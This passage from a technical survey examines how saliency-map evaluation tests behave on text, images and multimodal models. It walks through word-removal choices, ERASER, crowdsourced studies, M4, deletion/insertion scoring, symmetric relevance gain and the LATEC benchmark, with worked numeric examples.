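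Gradient methods need a further step on text, because a model represents each token by hundreds of numbers and the gradient's scores for those numbers must be combined into one. Ding and Koehn multiply each gradient by the matching number in the embedding and add up the products. In a preliminary trial, they found that using a vector norm instead did much worse. Image researchers call this product gradient times input, but Ding and Koehn report it as the vanilla gradient. A reader who compares "the gradient" in an image paper and a text paper may therefore be comparing two methods, and in Kindermans and colleagues' test on digits, the gradient passed while gradient times input failed.

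A test can score part of a phrase higher than the whole phrase. In the table above, a map that marks only "never" has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A map that marks "never uninteresting" gets 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, although the praise lies in the whole phrase. If the tester removes "never" and then "uninteresting", the output falls to 0.05 and then rises to 0.50. A tester who wants to know whether the model relies on the phrase should remove it as one unit. As with image patches, the tester should fix the units before computing any map and use the same ones for every method.

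### Ways to take a word out

Deleting a word from a sentence leaves no gap, unlike deleting part of an image. Deletion is one of at least six ways to remove "never" from the review.

| Removal | What the model receives | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The plot is uninteresting" | The result is a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning |
| Mask token | A placeholder between "is" and "uninteresting" | The classifier may not have met the placeholder in training |
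| Zero embedding | A list of zeros in the place of "never" | No real word has this embedding |
| Attention mask | The full sentence, with the position of "never" blocked inside the model | The model may not have met such gaps in training |
| Another word | "The plot is often uninteresting" | The new word brings its own meaning |
| Average over likely words | Many versions, whose outputs the tester averages | It takes many runs, and the result depends on what counts as likely |

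Deleting the word lowers the output by 0.85, but that drop measures the effect of making the opposite claim. Using a placeholder or averaging over likely words better measures how the model responds without the information the word provides. However, a placeholder can be unlike anything in the training data, as a grey patch can in an image.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared all of these except swapping in a single other word. They also questioned the usual reason for worrying about strange inputs, which is Hooker and colleagues' argument that nobody can tell whether a drop comes from the missing information or from the strangeness. Hase and colleagues replied that, for one trained model, replacing the words is clearly what changed the output.

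They say the problem is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but a model's response to something it never saw depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. Their example is a BERT model that classifies single words by sentiment, trained on a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the only word with a mask token always gives the same input, and no training example taught the model how to classify it. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random starts, both give "wonderful" 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.20 and the other 0.80. The importance of "wonderful" is then 0.75 in one copy and 0.15 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

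Hase and colleagues solve this by including damaged texts in the training. For every text in a batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, with the same label. Averaged over six data sets, this lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points and made the models much more robust to removal. The extra training helped far more than the choice of how to remove words, although some ways of removing them produced less strange inputs than others. The method resembles the training with deleted image patches described earlier and has the same limit for deployed models.

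Because a sentence has few words, a tester can also search directly for the set of words that does best on a removal test. Hase and colleagues compared several search algorithms with LIME, integrated gradients and other methods, giving each the same amount of computation. They also included a random search, which tries sets of words at random and keeps the best. Only one of their own algorithms beat random search consistently, and it improved on the second-best method by up to 5.4 points in sufficiency and 17 points in comprehensiveness. Beating a single random ordering is therefore a weak test of a saliency method.

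### What counts as a small change

A map test requires a change to the input that does not alter the model's answer. Swapping "uninteresting" for "boring" keeps the meaning and the number of words, so the tester can compare the two maps word by word. A paraphrase such as "The story always holds your attention" also keeps the meaning, but it shares only the word "the" with the original sentence, so the tester cannot directly line up the maps.

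Adding noise to the embeddings is the closest equivalent to adding noise to pixels, because the tester can make the noise as slight as they like. But the noisy embedding doesn't correspond to any word, and the noise has no natural scale. Ding and Koehn tie the scale to the size of the embedding matrix, using a factor of 0.15 that they chose by trial on a small held-out set.

The distance between two texts is a poor guide to how much a change in wording alters the meaning. "The plot is never interesting" differs from the original by two letters and means the opposite. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) tested distance as a measure in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*. They study the explanations that language models write for their own answers, but the same difficulty applies to saliency maps. A person rated 96 altered questions from 0 (the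 change doesn't affect the reasoning) to 3 (it clearly shifts support to another answer), and a second person who rated a subset agreed closely. The distance between the embeddings of the original and altered questions barely correlated with the ratings (−0.10). The ratings of a large language model given the same guide and some worked examples had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings.

Their experiments also show why the tester has to check the output after every change. Four small open models often changed their answers to more than 20% of the questions whose alteration was rated 0, a rating that includes plain paraphrases.

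### Bird photographs and verb agreement

Boggust and colleagues cite one paper for images and one for language. The image paper, *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022), starts from a limitation of the deletion and insertion tests, which use only the order of the scores. Gomez and colleagues stretched the scores of one saliency map so that its bright area shrank to a small spot. The order of the pixels stayed the same, so both tests gave the same results, although the two maps would look quite different to a viewer.

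Gomez and colleagues therefore propose measures that use the scores themselves. The first is sparsity, which they compute after rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1:

sparsity = largest score / average score = 1 / average rescaled score

A map with one small bright spot has a low average and therefore high sparsity. The measure doesn't involve the model, so a map that highlights the wrong spot can also be sparse.

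Deletion correlation and insertion correlation measure calibration, meaning whether the brightness of an area in the saliency map is proportional to its effect on the class score. For deletion correlation, the tester masks areas in order of their saliency scores, records the change in class score at each step, and correlates these changes with the saliency scores. Insertion correlation does the same while revealing areas of a blurred image.

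On photographs from a collection of 200 bird species, with a ResNet-50 network, RISE reached a deletion correlation of 0.57, while the other methods scored between 0.31 and 0.36. Insertion correlations were slightly negative for all of them, from −0.12 to −0.04, so an area's brightness on the saliency map was almost unrelated to the effect of revealing it. Gomez and colleagues point out that the methods were not designed for calibration. Their tests also use images unlike the training data. When they plotted the network's internal representations, images with 40% masked already lay far from normal photographs. They ran no user study, so it remains open whether calibrated or sparse maps help a viewer.

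Sparsity and calibration both give odd results on a sentence. Sparsity can't exceed the number of features, because the average rescaled score is at least 1 divided by that number. It can reach 196 on a 14 by 14 map, but only 5 on the five-word review sentence. Grad-CAM's average sparsity on the bird photographs was 5.28, which is impossible for a sentence that short.

Saliency maps for text also often have negative scores. If "never" scores 0.6, "uninteresting" −0.4 and the rest 0, rescaling raises the zeros to 0.4 and gives "uninteresting" a score of 0, as if it were the least important word. The sparsity is then 2.3, whereas taking absolute values first gives 3.0.

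For deletion correlation, suppose the map gives "never" 0.6, "uninteresting" 0.4 and the other words 0, and that removing any of the other words doesn't change the output. Removing "never" lowers the output by 0.85 and removing "uninteresting" raises it by 0.45, so the correlation is 0.47. If the tester treats the two words as one phrase, the correlation is 1.

In their paper on language models, Ding and Koehn tested three saliency methods on networks that predict the next word. The methods were the gradient (multiplied by the embedding, as described above), SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The networks were an LSTM and a QRNN, which read text one word after another, and a Transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

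Their plausibility test checks saliency scores against grammar. A model predicting whether a verb is singular or plural should rely on nouns of the same number, so the highest-scored noun of that number should outscore the highest-scored noun of the other number. If the model predicts the wrong form, the expected order reverses. They also built a version for pronouns and gender. They replaced the model's last layer with a small classifier that predicts only the number or the gender, because next-word predictions depend on much besides grammar.

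For input consistency, they swap nouns, as in the nun and woman example, and correlate the saliency maps from before and after the swap. For model consistency, they train a smaller model to imitate the original and correlate the two models' maps for the same sentence. The smaller Transformer has 4 layers instead of 16, and the smaller versions of the other two models each have one layer fewer than the originals. These correlations are for one set of artificial sentences about gender, in cases where the model predicts a feminine pronoun.

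| Test | Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (share of cases passed) | Transformer | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| | LSTM | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Input consistency (correlation) | Transformer | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| | LSTM | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Model consistency (correlation) | Transformer | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| | LSTM | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.44 |

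SmoothGrad passed 98% of the plausibility cases on the LSTM, but its maps for the LSTM and for a smaller model trained to imitate the LSTM's outputs were almost unrelated. The model consistency test makes the strong assumption that the two models produce their outputs in the same way. If the smaller model relies on different words, its maps should differ.

The image paper and the language paper therefore differ in much more than their data, although Boggust and colleagues classify both under perceptual correspondence. Only Gomez and colleagues mask parts of the input, and only Ding and Koehn's plausibility test relies on human expectations. To isolate the effect of the data, a tester would have to run the same test on images and text, for instance by checking calibration on both.

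A remark by Ding and Koehn has the same weakness. They note that SmoothGrad and integrated gradients do not always improve consistency on language, whereas Yeh and colleagues found that both did on images. But Yeh and colleagues added slight noise to the input and measured the largest distance between maps, while Ding and Koehn swapped nouns and measured correlation. The different results could therefore come from the data, the perturbation or the measure of consistency.

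### Removal scores on text, and what readers make of the words

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) adapts the removal test to text on a larger scale. It collects seven data sets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. The average length ranges from 16 tokens for pairs of short sentences to 4,761 for reports of clinical trials. To handle this range, it removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and averages the results. Even so, 1% is about 48 tokens in an average trial report but less than one in an average sentence pair.

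They evaluated attention weights (how strongly the model links each token to its summary of the text), the gradient, LIME and random numbers. The table shows results for three of the seven data sets. Agreement measures how well the scores match the passages people marked, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | Measure | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
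| | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| | Agreement with people | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| Sentence pairs | Comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |
| | Agreement with people | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |
| Trial reports | Comprehensiveness | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| | Sufficiency | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
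| | Agreement with people | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

LIME was best on both removal scores for film reviews and sentence pairs, but it makes its maps by removing words, which gives it an advantage on a test that also removes words. On the trial reports, attention matched people's marks far better than the other methods, yet removing the tokens it ranked highest changed nothing. The classifier was also poor at this task, so there may have been little for a map to explain. The negative sufficiency scores mean the model was more confident when given only the marked words than when given the whole report.

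*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can classify a text from the words that a saliency method selects. The test used 100 film reviews and 100 news items that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly. Crowd workers saw only the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words of a text, with dots in place of the others, and had to name its class. Five workers judged each version, and the most common answer counted. A method's score is the share of correct answers over the five lengths, with more weight on the shorter ones.

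Integrated gradients did best in the crowd test, with 82.3 out of 100 on reviews and 82.0 on news. LIME scored below randomly chosen words on both reviews (39.0 against 42.9) and news (62.9 against 64.1). But LIME came first in both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the removal scores that Lu and colleagues took from an earlier study of film reviews. These results are compatible because removal tests measure how words affect the model's prediction, while the crowd test measures whether they help a reader identify the class. If a classifier relies on words that mean little to people, an accurate map will do badly with the crowd.

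The classifier's errors support the same conclusion. Another 400 workers judged texts that the classifier had labelled wrongly. Using the top five words from integrated gradients, they identified the true class of 21 of 100 reviews, compared with 74 of 100 when the classifier was correct. A faithful map of a wrong prediction should lead readers to the wrong class, so the low figure does not count against the method. Lu and colleagues also take it as a sign that the maps expose the classifier's mistakes.

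Lu and colleagues use the name "Flip" for cases where readers recognise the class from a few words and then fail when they see more. Readers classified one negative review correctly from 5 or 10 words but wrongly from 20, 30 and 40, probably because words such as "well" misled them. Lu and colleagues argue that this rarely happens with pictures, since anyone who recognises a cat from 5% of the pixels will also recognise it from 20%. They support this with an example but give no count for images.

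Of the 100 reviews, 28 flipped with integrated gradients and 54 with LIME. But 42 also flipped with random words, and no worker saw the same text twice, so some flips must come from disagreement between the people who judged the shorter and longer versions. Even so, a tester who shows readers only one number of words may get a verdict that would be reversed with a different number.

### The same metrics on images and on text

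A fairer comparison applies one set of tests to both kinds of data. Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4*, did this in 2023 with nine image classifiers and five text classifiers. The image models were five convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which they ran on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The text models were all transformers of the BERT type, which they ran on film reviews. They used five metrics:

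- **MoRF** is the average drop in output when the most relevant features go first.
- **ABPC** is the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves.
- **PScore** is the similarity between a model's map and the average map of several models for the same input.
- **INFD** is infidelity, the only one of the five where lower is better.
- **SynScore** is the match between a map and patches that the testers painted into the training images as the only clue to the label.

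PScore assumes that good models rely on the same features. A model that uses an unusual but real cue gets a low score no matter how accurate its saliency map is.

Li and colleagues correlated the metrics across pairs of a model and a saliency method. The coefficients ranged from 0.58, between ABPC and PScore, to −0.59, between INFD and PScore. A low INFD is good, so the negative coefficient shows about as much agreement as the positive one. ABPC and INFD also agreed (−0.44). MoRF had almost no relation to PScore (−0.01) or INFD (−0.06) and only a weak one to ABPC (0.29), although MoRF is half of what ABPC measures. On a ResNet-50, random numbers scored 0.599 on MoRF and Grad-CAM scored 0.628, while on ABPC they scored 0.008 and 0.424, so subtracting the MoRF curve from the LeRF curve greatly widened the gap between them.

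These correlations probably cover only images. The significance levels that Li and colleagues report fit a sample of 35 pairs, which is the number of image pairs in their results. Including the text models would bring the sample to 65.

To rank the methods, they standardised each metric within each model and added the five results, reversing the sign of INFD. A score of 0 is average for the methods compared on that model. The table below averages the methods' scores separately over the four vision transformers and the five text models. BT (in two versions, H and T) and GA are methods designed for transformers.

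| Method | Vision transformers | Text transformers |
|---|---|---|
| BT, version H | 3.05 | 0.68 |
| BT, version T | 2.88 | 1.02 |
| GA | −3.26 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.71 | 1.14 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.95 | −4.20 |
| LIME | Left out | 1.26 |

SmoothGrad came last on all five text models, but it beat integrated gradients on three of the four vision transformers. Li and colleagues suspect that the right amount of noise is hard to find for embeddings. Integrated gradients did much better on text than on the vision transformers, but it also did well on some convolutional image networks. No method was best on every model. BT ranked first on every vision transformer but near the bottom on the large BERT model, and integrated gradients led on RoBERTa but trailed on DistilBERT.

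The image results leave out LIME because its image version groups pixels into superpixels to save computation. This gives one score per region, while the other methods score finer units, so Li and colleagues judged the comparison unfair. Text needed no grouping, so they included LIME there. They attribute part of its high score on text to the overlap between its procedure and the MoRF and ABPC tests. Leaving LIME out of the image comparison also affects the other methods' scores, since each score is relative to the methods compared.

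The study comes closer to isolating the effect of the data than any pair of separate papers, but it also changes several other things. The image models choose among 1,000 classes and the text models between two, and the networks differ in design and training. The metrics may not match, because Li and colleagues' chart of how much the methods differ shows all five metrics for images but only MoRF, ABPC and PScore for text. The rankings on images do not carry over to text, but the study can't establish why.

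### Models that take images and text together

Some models answer questions about pictures. Running the image test on the picture and the text test on the question can mislead, because the model may be able to get the answer from either input. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, gives the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and a doctor's notes. Separate maps might highlight a cloudy area of the lung and the word "cough", and both would look sensible. The model may still have ignored the X-ray and learned that "cough" tends to accompany the diagnosis. Agarwal proposes removing one input and observing how the map for the other changes.

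In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (May 2026) measured how much separate image and text tests can disagree. They applied eight saliency methods and a random baseline to three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using three sets of questions about images. For the image test, they replaced patches with a heavily blurred copy. For the text test, they replaced question words with padding tokens, which normally only fill up short inputs, and left the surrounding instructions unchanged. The score for each test was the insertion area minus the deletion area.

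Across all the data, the methods' image and text rankings had a rank correlation of −0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.22 on questions about whether an object is present and 0.50 on a set designed to need both inputs. With only nine methods, neither of these two correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Their explanation is that the image can be redundant. If a model can answer "Is there a tennis racket?" from the wording and its general tendencies, removing the racket from the picture doesn't change its output. A perfect saliency map of the picture then gets the worst possible deletion score. It also gets a perfect insertion score, but so does a random map, because the model is confident before the first patch is inserted.

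The detailed results suggest that noise also played a part. On the questions about objects, the image scores of all methods for the Qwen2.5-VL model lay between −0.003 and 0.007, and random numbers scored −0.002. Ranking methods by such scores means very little, so the ranking can't be expected to match any other ranking. The text test has a different problem on the LLaVA-1.5 model. With a random order, the words revealed during insertion and the words left during deletion are both random sets, so the areas under the two curves should cancel out and give a score near zero. The random map scored −0.633, so something other than redundancy must have distorted that test.

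To replace the separate tests, Ky and colleagues measure the interaction between the two inputs. After removing the top-ranked patches, the top-ranked words, or both, they compute

interaction = f(both removed) − f(patches removed) − f(words removed) + f(nothing removed)

where f is the model's confidence in its original answer. They do the same while revealing features, starting from a blurred image and an empty question, and average the results over all steps. Suppose that the model needs both inputs, and that its confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.1 when either one loses its key features. The interaction is 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8. If a map marks irrelevant features, nothing changes, and the interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.9 = 0.

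The formula gives a strange result in the redundant case that motivated it. If either input is enough, the confidence drops only when both lose their key features, so an accurate map scores 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.9 = −0.8, which is worse than the 0 for a map that marks only unimportant features. The measure gives high scores to maps that find features the model uses in combination, which is narrower than measuring faithfulness. It makes more sense on the question sets Ky and colleagues chose, whose questions are hard to answer from the text alone.

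On 200 examples, the measure's rankings of maps had a correlation of 0.92 with those of an established index of interactions from game theory, and it took 11 seconds per example instead of 281. Three methods based on the model's attention did best, scoring 0.099 to 0.102, against 0.073 for random numbers. Two methods made specially for image-and-text models reached only 0.081. Scores varied widely between questions, with standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.14, but the study had enough questions to make the differences from random statistically reliable. Integrated gradients may have scored lower because Ky and colleagues approximated the path from baseline to input in 5 steps, where Ding and Koehn used 100.

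The text side of these models is a large language model, so the choice of which output to explain is less obvious than with a classifier. The model generates its answer token by token, and a saliency method produces a separate map for each token. Ky and colleagues explain only the token that contains the answer, such as "Yes" or the letter of a choice, given the prompt and everything generated before it. Their f is the joint probability of the tokens in the answer, which is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it.

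This works for short answers. For a reply of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the joint probability is only 0.12 before the tester removes anything, and it falls as the reply gets longer. A paraphrase of the reply would also count as a different output. Ky and colleagues did not test open-ended replies. They also left out commercial models because the companies don't give access to the raw scores the tests need.

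## Scoring and ranking the methods

To rank saliency methods with a removal test, the tester turns each map's output curve into a number, then combines the numbers from many images or texts. Papers do this in several ways, and the choice can change which method ranks first.

### From a curve to a number

Most papers report the area under the curve, which is close to the average output over all the steps. Suppose that a model responds like this to an input with three features, a, b and c:

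| Features removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| a | 0.4 |
| b | 0.5 |
| c | 0.8 |
| a and b | 0.3 |
| a and c | 0.38 |
| b and c | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.1 |

One map ranks the features a, b, c. In MoRF order (most relevant first), the output goes from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the average is 0.425. In LeRF order (least relevant first), it goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the average is 0.5. Here are three of the six possible maps:

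| Map | MoRF average (lower is better) | LeRF average (higher is better) | LeRF minus MoRF (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.425 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| b, a, c | 0.45 | 0.545 | 0.095 |
| b, c, a | 0.425 | 0.445 | 0.02 |

The ranking a, b, c beats b, a, c on MoRF and loses to it on LeRF. Removing a alone lowers the output the most, so a map that ranks a first has an early advantage under MoRF. Near the end of a LeRF run, only the top-ranked feature is left, and the output is 0.38 with b alone and 0.2 with a alone. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict in the same way. The ranking b, a, c wins on Li and colleagues' ABPC, which is LeRF minus MoRF.

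MoRF also has two joint winners in this example, a, b, c and b, c, a, which disagree about which feature matters least. The best single feature to remove is a, but the best pair to remove is b and c, so no order is best at both steps. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) gives the condition for one order to be best at every step: the best set of each size has to contain the best set of the size below. The paper states this condition for the features that the tester keeps, and the example meets it for those features. The best feature to keep is b and the best pair to keep is a and b, so b, a, c is the best possible order for LeRF.

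Papers also calculate the average differently. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) leaves out the unaltered image, which would lower the MoRF average of a, b, c from 0.425 to 0.267. This doesn't affect which map scores best as long as the curves run to the end, but it means numbers from different papers can't be compared.

Stopping early can change which map scores best. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels, because heavily altered images are the least like the training data. If the tester in the example stops after one removal, the gap between the two outputs is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for a, b, c and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for b, a, c, so the map a, b, c now has the better combined score.

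A photograph has too many pixels for testers to run the model after removing each one, so they remove blocks or evaluate only some of the steps. Møller and colleagues show that averaging over randomly chosen steps gives the right area under the curve on average, and they bound the error. If the outputs along a curve have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the tester samples 20 steps, the typical error is about 0.3/√20 = 0.07 for one image. Published differences between methods are often smaller than that, so the tester has to average over many images.

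### Insertion minus deletion

If the blank canvas and the replacement value are the same, revealing the top-ranked features produces the same images as removing the lowest-ranked ones. The insertion area then equals the LeRF area, and insertion minus deletion equals LeRF minus MoRF. Several recent papers measure faithfulness by this difference, including *Learn to Rank* (2026), which tests maps for vision transformers.

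The two differences are no longer equal when the tester starts insertion from a blurred image but deletes pixels by setting them to zero, as Petsiuk and colleagues did and Møller and colleagues still do. If a random order averages 0.5 for insertion and 0.2 for deletion, a map of random numbers scores 0.3 (0.5 − 0.2). A method's score then means little unless the paper also reports the random map's score.

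Møller and colleagues also prove that the insertion and deletion areas add up to 1 when both tests use the same replacement, so one area would be enough. But the deletion formula in their proof removes the least relevant features first, the reverse of the usual test. With the usual order, the two areas give different information. In the example, the orders a, b, c and b, c, a have the same deletion area but different insertion areas.

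### What a random map scores

The average curve of all six orders in the example runs from 0.9 to 0.567, 0.293 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.465. This is the random baseline, and it is the same for MoRF and LeRF because the reverse of a random order is also random. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, score each map by its gain over this baseline:

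MoRF gain = random baseline − MoRF average

LeRF gain = LeRF average − random baseline

For the map a, b, c, the gains are 0.04 and 0.035, and for b, a, c, they are 0.015 and 0.08. Blücher and colleagues call the sum of the two gains the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). The baseline cancels in this sum, which leaves LeRF minus MoRF. One equation in the paper reverses which direction is better for MoRF and LeRF, but the paper's diagram of the curves and its later formulas use the directions given here.

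The random baseline limits how much a saliency map can gain under each order of removal. A MoRF average cannot fall below 0, so the largest possible MoRF gain is the baseline itself. A LeRF average cannot exceed 1, so the largest possible LeRF gain is 1 minus the baseline. If the replacement damages images so badly that the random baseline is 0.1, a perfect map can gain at most 0.1 under MoRF but up to 0.9 under LeRF. With a baseline of 0.8, the limits are 0.8 under MoRF and 0.2 under LeRF. Blücher and colleagues checked this by measuring the distance between the curves of different saliency methods. The distance rose with the random baseline under MoRF (a correlation of 0.88) and fell with it under LeRF (−0.92).

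Blücher and colleagues also use the baseline to judge the altered images. A high baseline means that the model still recognises an image after random removals, so they consider its output more reliable. For MoRF, the settings that separate the methods best are also the most reliable. For LeRF, the settings that separate them best are the least reliable, and Blücher and colleagues recommend a baseline in the middle. However, a high baseline can also come from information leakage. The baseline rose for the simple replacements when they used patches that followed the outlines of objects, which they say is likely due to leakage through the outlines.

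### Forty settings and their rankings

To see how much the settings matter, Blücher and colleagues ran the same removal test in 40 settings on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images. The settings combined five ways to fill in the removed patches, four patch counts (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training. The patches were filled with the average colour, content from a random training image, a colour from the image itself, or the output of a classical inpainting algorithm or a diffusion model. In each setting they ranked the gradient, integrated gradients, versions of both averaged over noisy copies of the image, gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and random numbers.

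MoRF produced 17 different rankings and LeRF produced 23. When the perturbation used content from training images, integrated gradients beat LRP and the gradient under MoRF but lost to both under LeRF. When it used the diffusion model, these results were reversed. A researcher could therefore make integrated gradients look better than the other two methods by choosing a suitable test.

The combined score, SRG, produced only 7 different rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the order. Its scores also varied less. Across the 40 settings, the variance of LRP's score was 0.0005 for SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the MoRF gain and 0.0128 for the LeRF gain.

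Blücher and colleagues also measured how much each choice matters, in two ways. First, in a separate set of comparisons that also varied patch shape and added a vision transformer, they changed one choice at a time and recorded how much the random baseline moved. Second, they scored how close each of the 40 rankings came to the most common one and correlated these scores with each choice.

| Choice | Movement of the random baseline | Correlation with closeness, MoRF | Correlation with closeness, LeRF |
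|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | 0.188 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches | 0.074 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Model | 0.055 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Patch shape | 0.037 | Not varied | Not varied |

The replacement value affected the baseline by far the most, but the number of patches mattered at least as much for the rankings. The comparison even favors the replacement value, because replacements have no natural order and Blücher and colleagues used whichever order gave the highest correlation. The random baseline had a correlation of 0.79 under MoRF and 0.45 under LeRF, so for MoRF it predicted the outcome better than any single choice did.

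Simple replacements, such as the average colour, left images more recognisable with a few large patches, while inpainting did better with many small ones. The model's effect came largely from how it was trained. One of the two ResNet-50 networks had been trained on heavily altered images, and it still identified the object with high confidence when most of the picture was a flat colour.

Finally, they ranked a wider set of methods by SRG, using 25 patches, the classical inpainting algorithm and the ResNet-50 with standard training. The Shapley values behind SHAP ranked highest, scoring 0.47 when they used the same replacement as the test and 0.40 with the worst-matched replacement. LRP scored 0.35, the gradient 0.25, integrated gradients 0.23 and gradient times input 0.05. Ignoring the signs of the scores raised gradient times input to 0.19, so a paper also has to state how it treats negative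 scores.

Blücher and colleagues take the 0.40 as reassurance that the choice of replacement does not dominate the result. The reassurance is only partial, because the Shapley values keep one advantage even when the test uses a different replacement. They were computed by removing the same 25 patches that the test removed, while the gradient methods score single pixels, which the testers then averaged within each patch.

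### Stable rankings and correct rankings

Blücher and colleagues conclude that SRG resolves the disagreement between removal tests. Their evidence shows that SRG makes the rankings more stable, but not that the stable ranking is right. They measured disagreement as distance from the most common ranking, which can be wrong if most settings share a fault. For example, a score that listed the methods alphabetically would produce the same ranking in all 40 settings without measuring how good the methods are. Some variation in the rankings may also be correct, since half the settings used a different network and a saliency method may explain one network better than another.

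SRG removes the part of the replacement's effect that is the same for every map, namely the level of the random baseline, but not the effects that differ from map to map. The two-feature model from earlier, 3a + 2b with a = 1 and b = 2, shows this. With zero as the replacement, a map that ranks b first has an SRG of 0.33 and a map that ranks a first has −0.33. With the averages as the replacement (0 for a and 1.8 for b), the map that ranks b first has −0.87 and the map that ranks a first has 0.87, so the ranking of the two maps reverses, as it did in the simpler test.

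*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) derives the same effect for linear models in general. Replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by the feature's weight times its value, so the best map for both deletion and insertion ranks features by that product. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and single-feature removal all do this. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by half the weight on average, so the best ranking depends only on the weights.

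Picard and colleagues conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad are the best methods in the noise case, but their proof has a sign error. In the two-feature model, adding 0.5 to a raises the output from 7 to 8.5, while adding 0.5 to b raises it only to 8. The map that ranks b first therefore scores better on MoRF than the gradient, which ranks a first. The gradient would score better if the tester subtracted the noise. The main conclusion holds either way, since the best order depends on the weights alone under noise but not under zeros.

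They also repeated the test of SRG with 10 replacements and 12 saliency methods, on 14,000 maps for a ResNet-50. The ranking still depended on the replacement, and they judged SRG to be as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues saw more stability because the earlier test left out the replacements that remove the most information.

This is good evidence that the replacement still matters under SRG, but weak evidence on how much SRG helps. Picard and colleagues show the rankings in a chart without counting them or measuring their agreement. Twelve methods can also be ordered in many more ways than seven. Picard and colleagues had found insertion rankings much more stable than deletion rankings on the same kind of network, so calling SRG as unstable as both is imprecise.

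Insertion's ranking looked stable, but Picard and colleagues' explanation for this suggests that the ranking deserves little trust. Insertion starts from a canvas unlike the training data, and about 80% of its score built up while the image was still unlike that data, whereas deletion collected most of its score on images close to the original. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion mainly gives high scores to maps that quickly make the image resemble the training data. The same maps do this well from almost any starting canvas, so the ranking hardly changes with the replacement. Insertion was slightly less stable on a vision transformer.

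### Ranking by many metrics at once

Another response to conflicting scores is to use many metrics. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, built LATEC, a benchmark with 17 saliency methods and 20 metrics. It covers photographs and other flat images, three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds (objects described by points in space), with three data sets and three models for each type of data, for a total of 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, six robustness and three how concise a map is.

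The metrics often ranked the same method differently. For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether its ranks varied less between metrics than random ranks would. For occlusion (removing one patch at a time), gradient times input and two other methods, this was true in only about 27% of cases. For KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by a weighted fit like that of LIME, it was true in a large majority of cases, but on images nearly all the faithfulness metrics ranked KernelSHAP close to the bottom.

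They therefore propose a scheme with three steps:

1. Take the median score over all the inputs, for each metric, data set and model.
2. Average these medians over the data sets and models, and rank the methods on each metric separately.
3. Report each method's average rank together with the spread of its ranks.

The spread of a method's ranks across metrics matters as much as their average. On images, LRP Attention, a method for transformers that combines attention with relevance propagation, ranked first by three faithfulness metrics, including region perturbation and ROAD, and 16th or 17th by three others. Its average rank of 7.5 makes it look fairly good, but no metric placed it seventh or eighth, and its quality depends on which metric suits the claim being made.

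Averaging ranks also weights every metric equally, however similar the metrics are. Six of the eleven faithfulness metrics score removal or insertion curves, so these curves have a large influence on the average. On the volume data, three other metrics rank all 17 methods in exactly the same order, so that order counts three times. LRP Attention is first in that order and has an average rank of 6.2 on volumes. If the shared order counted only once, its average rank would be 7.3.

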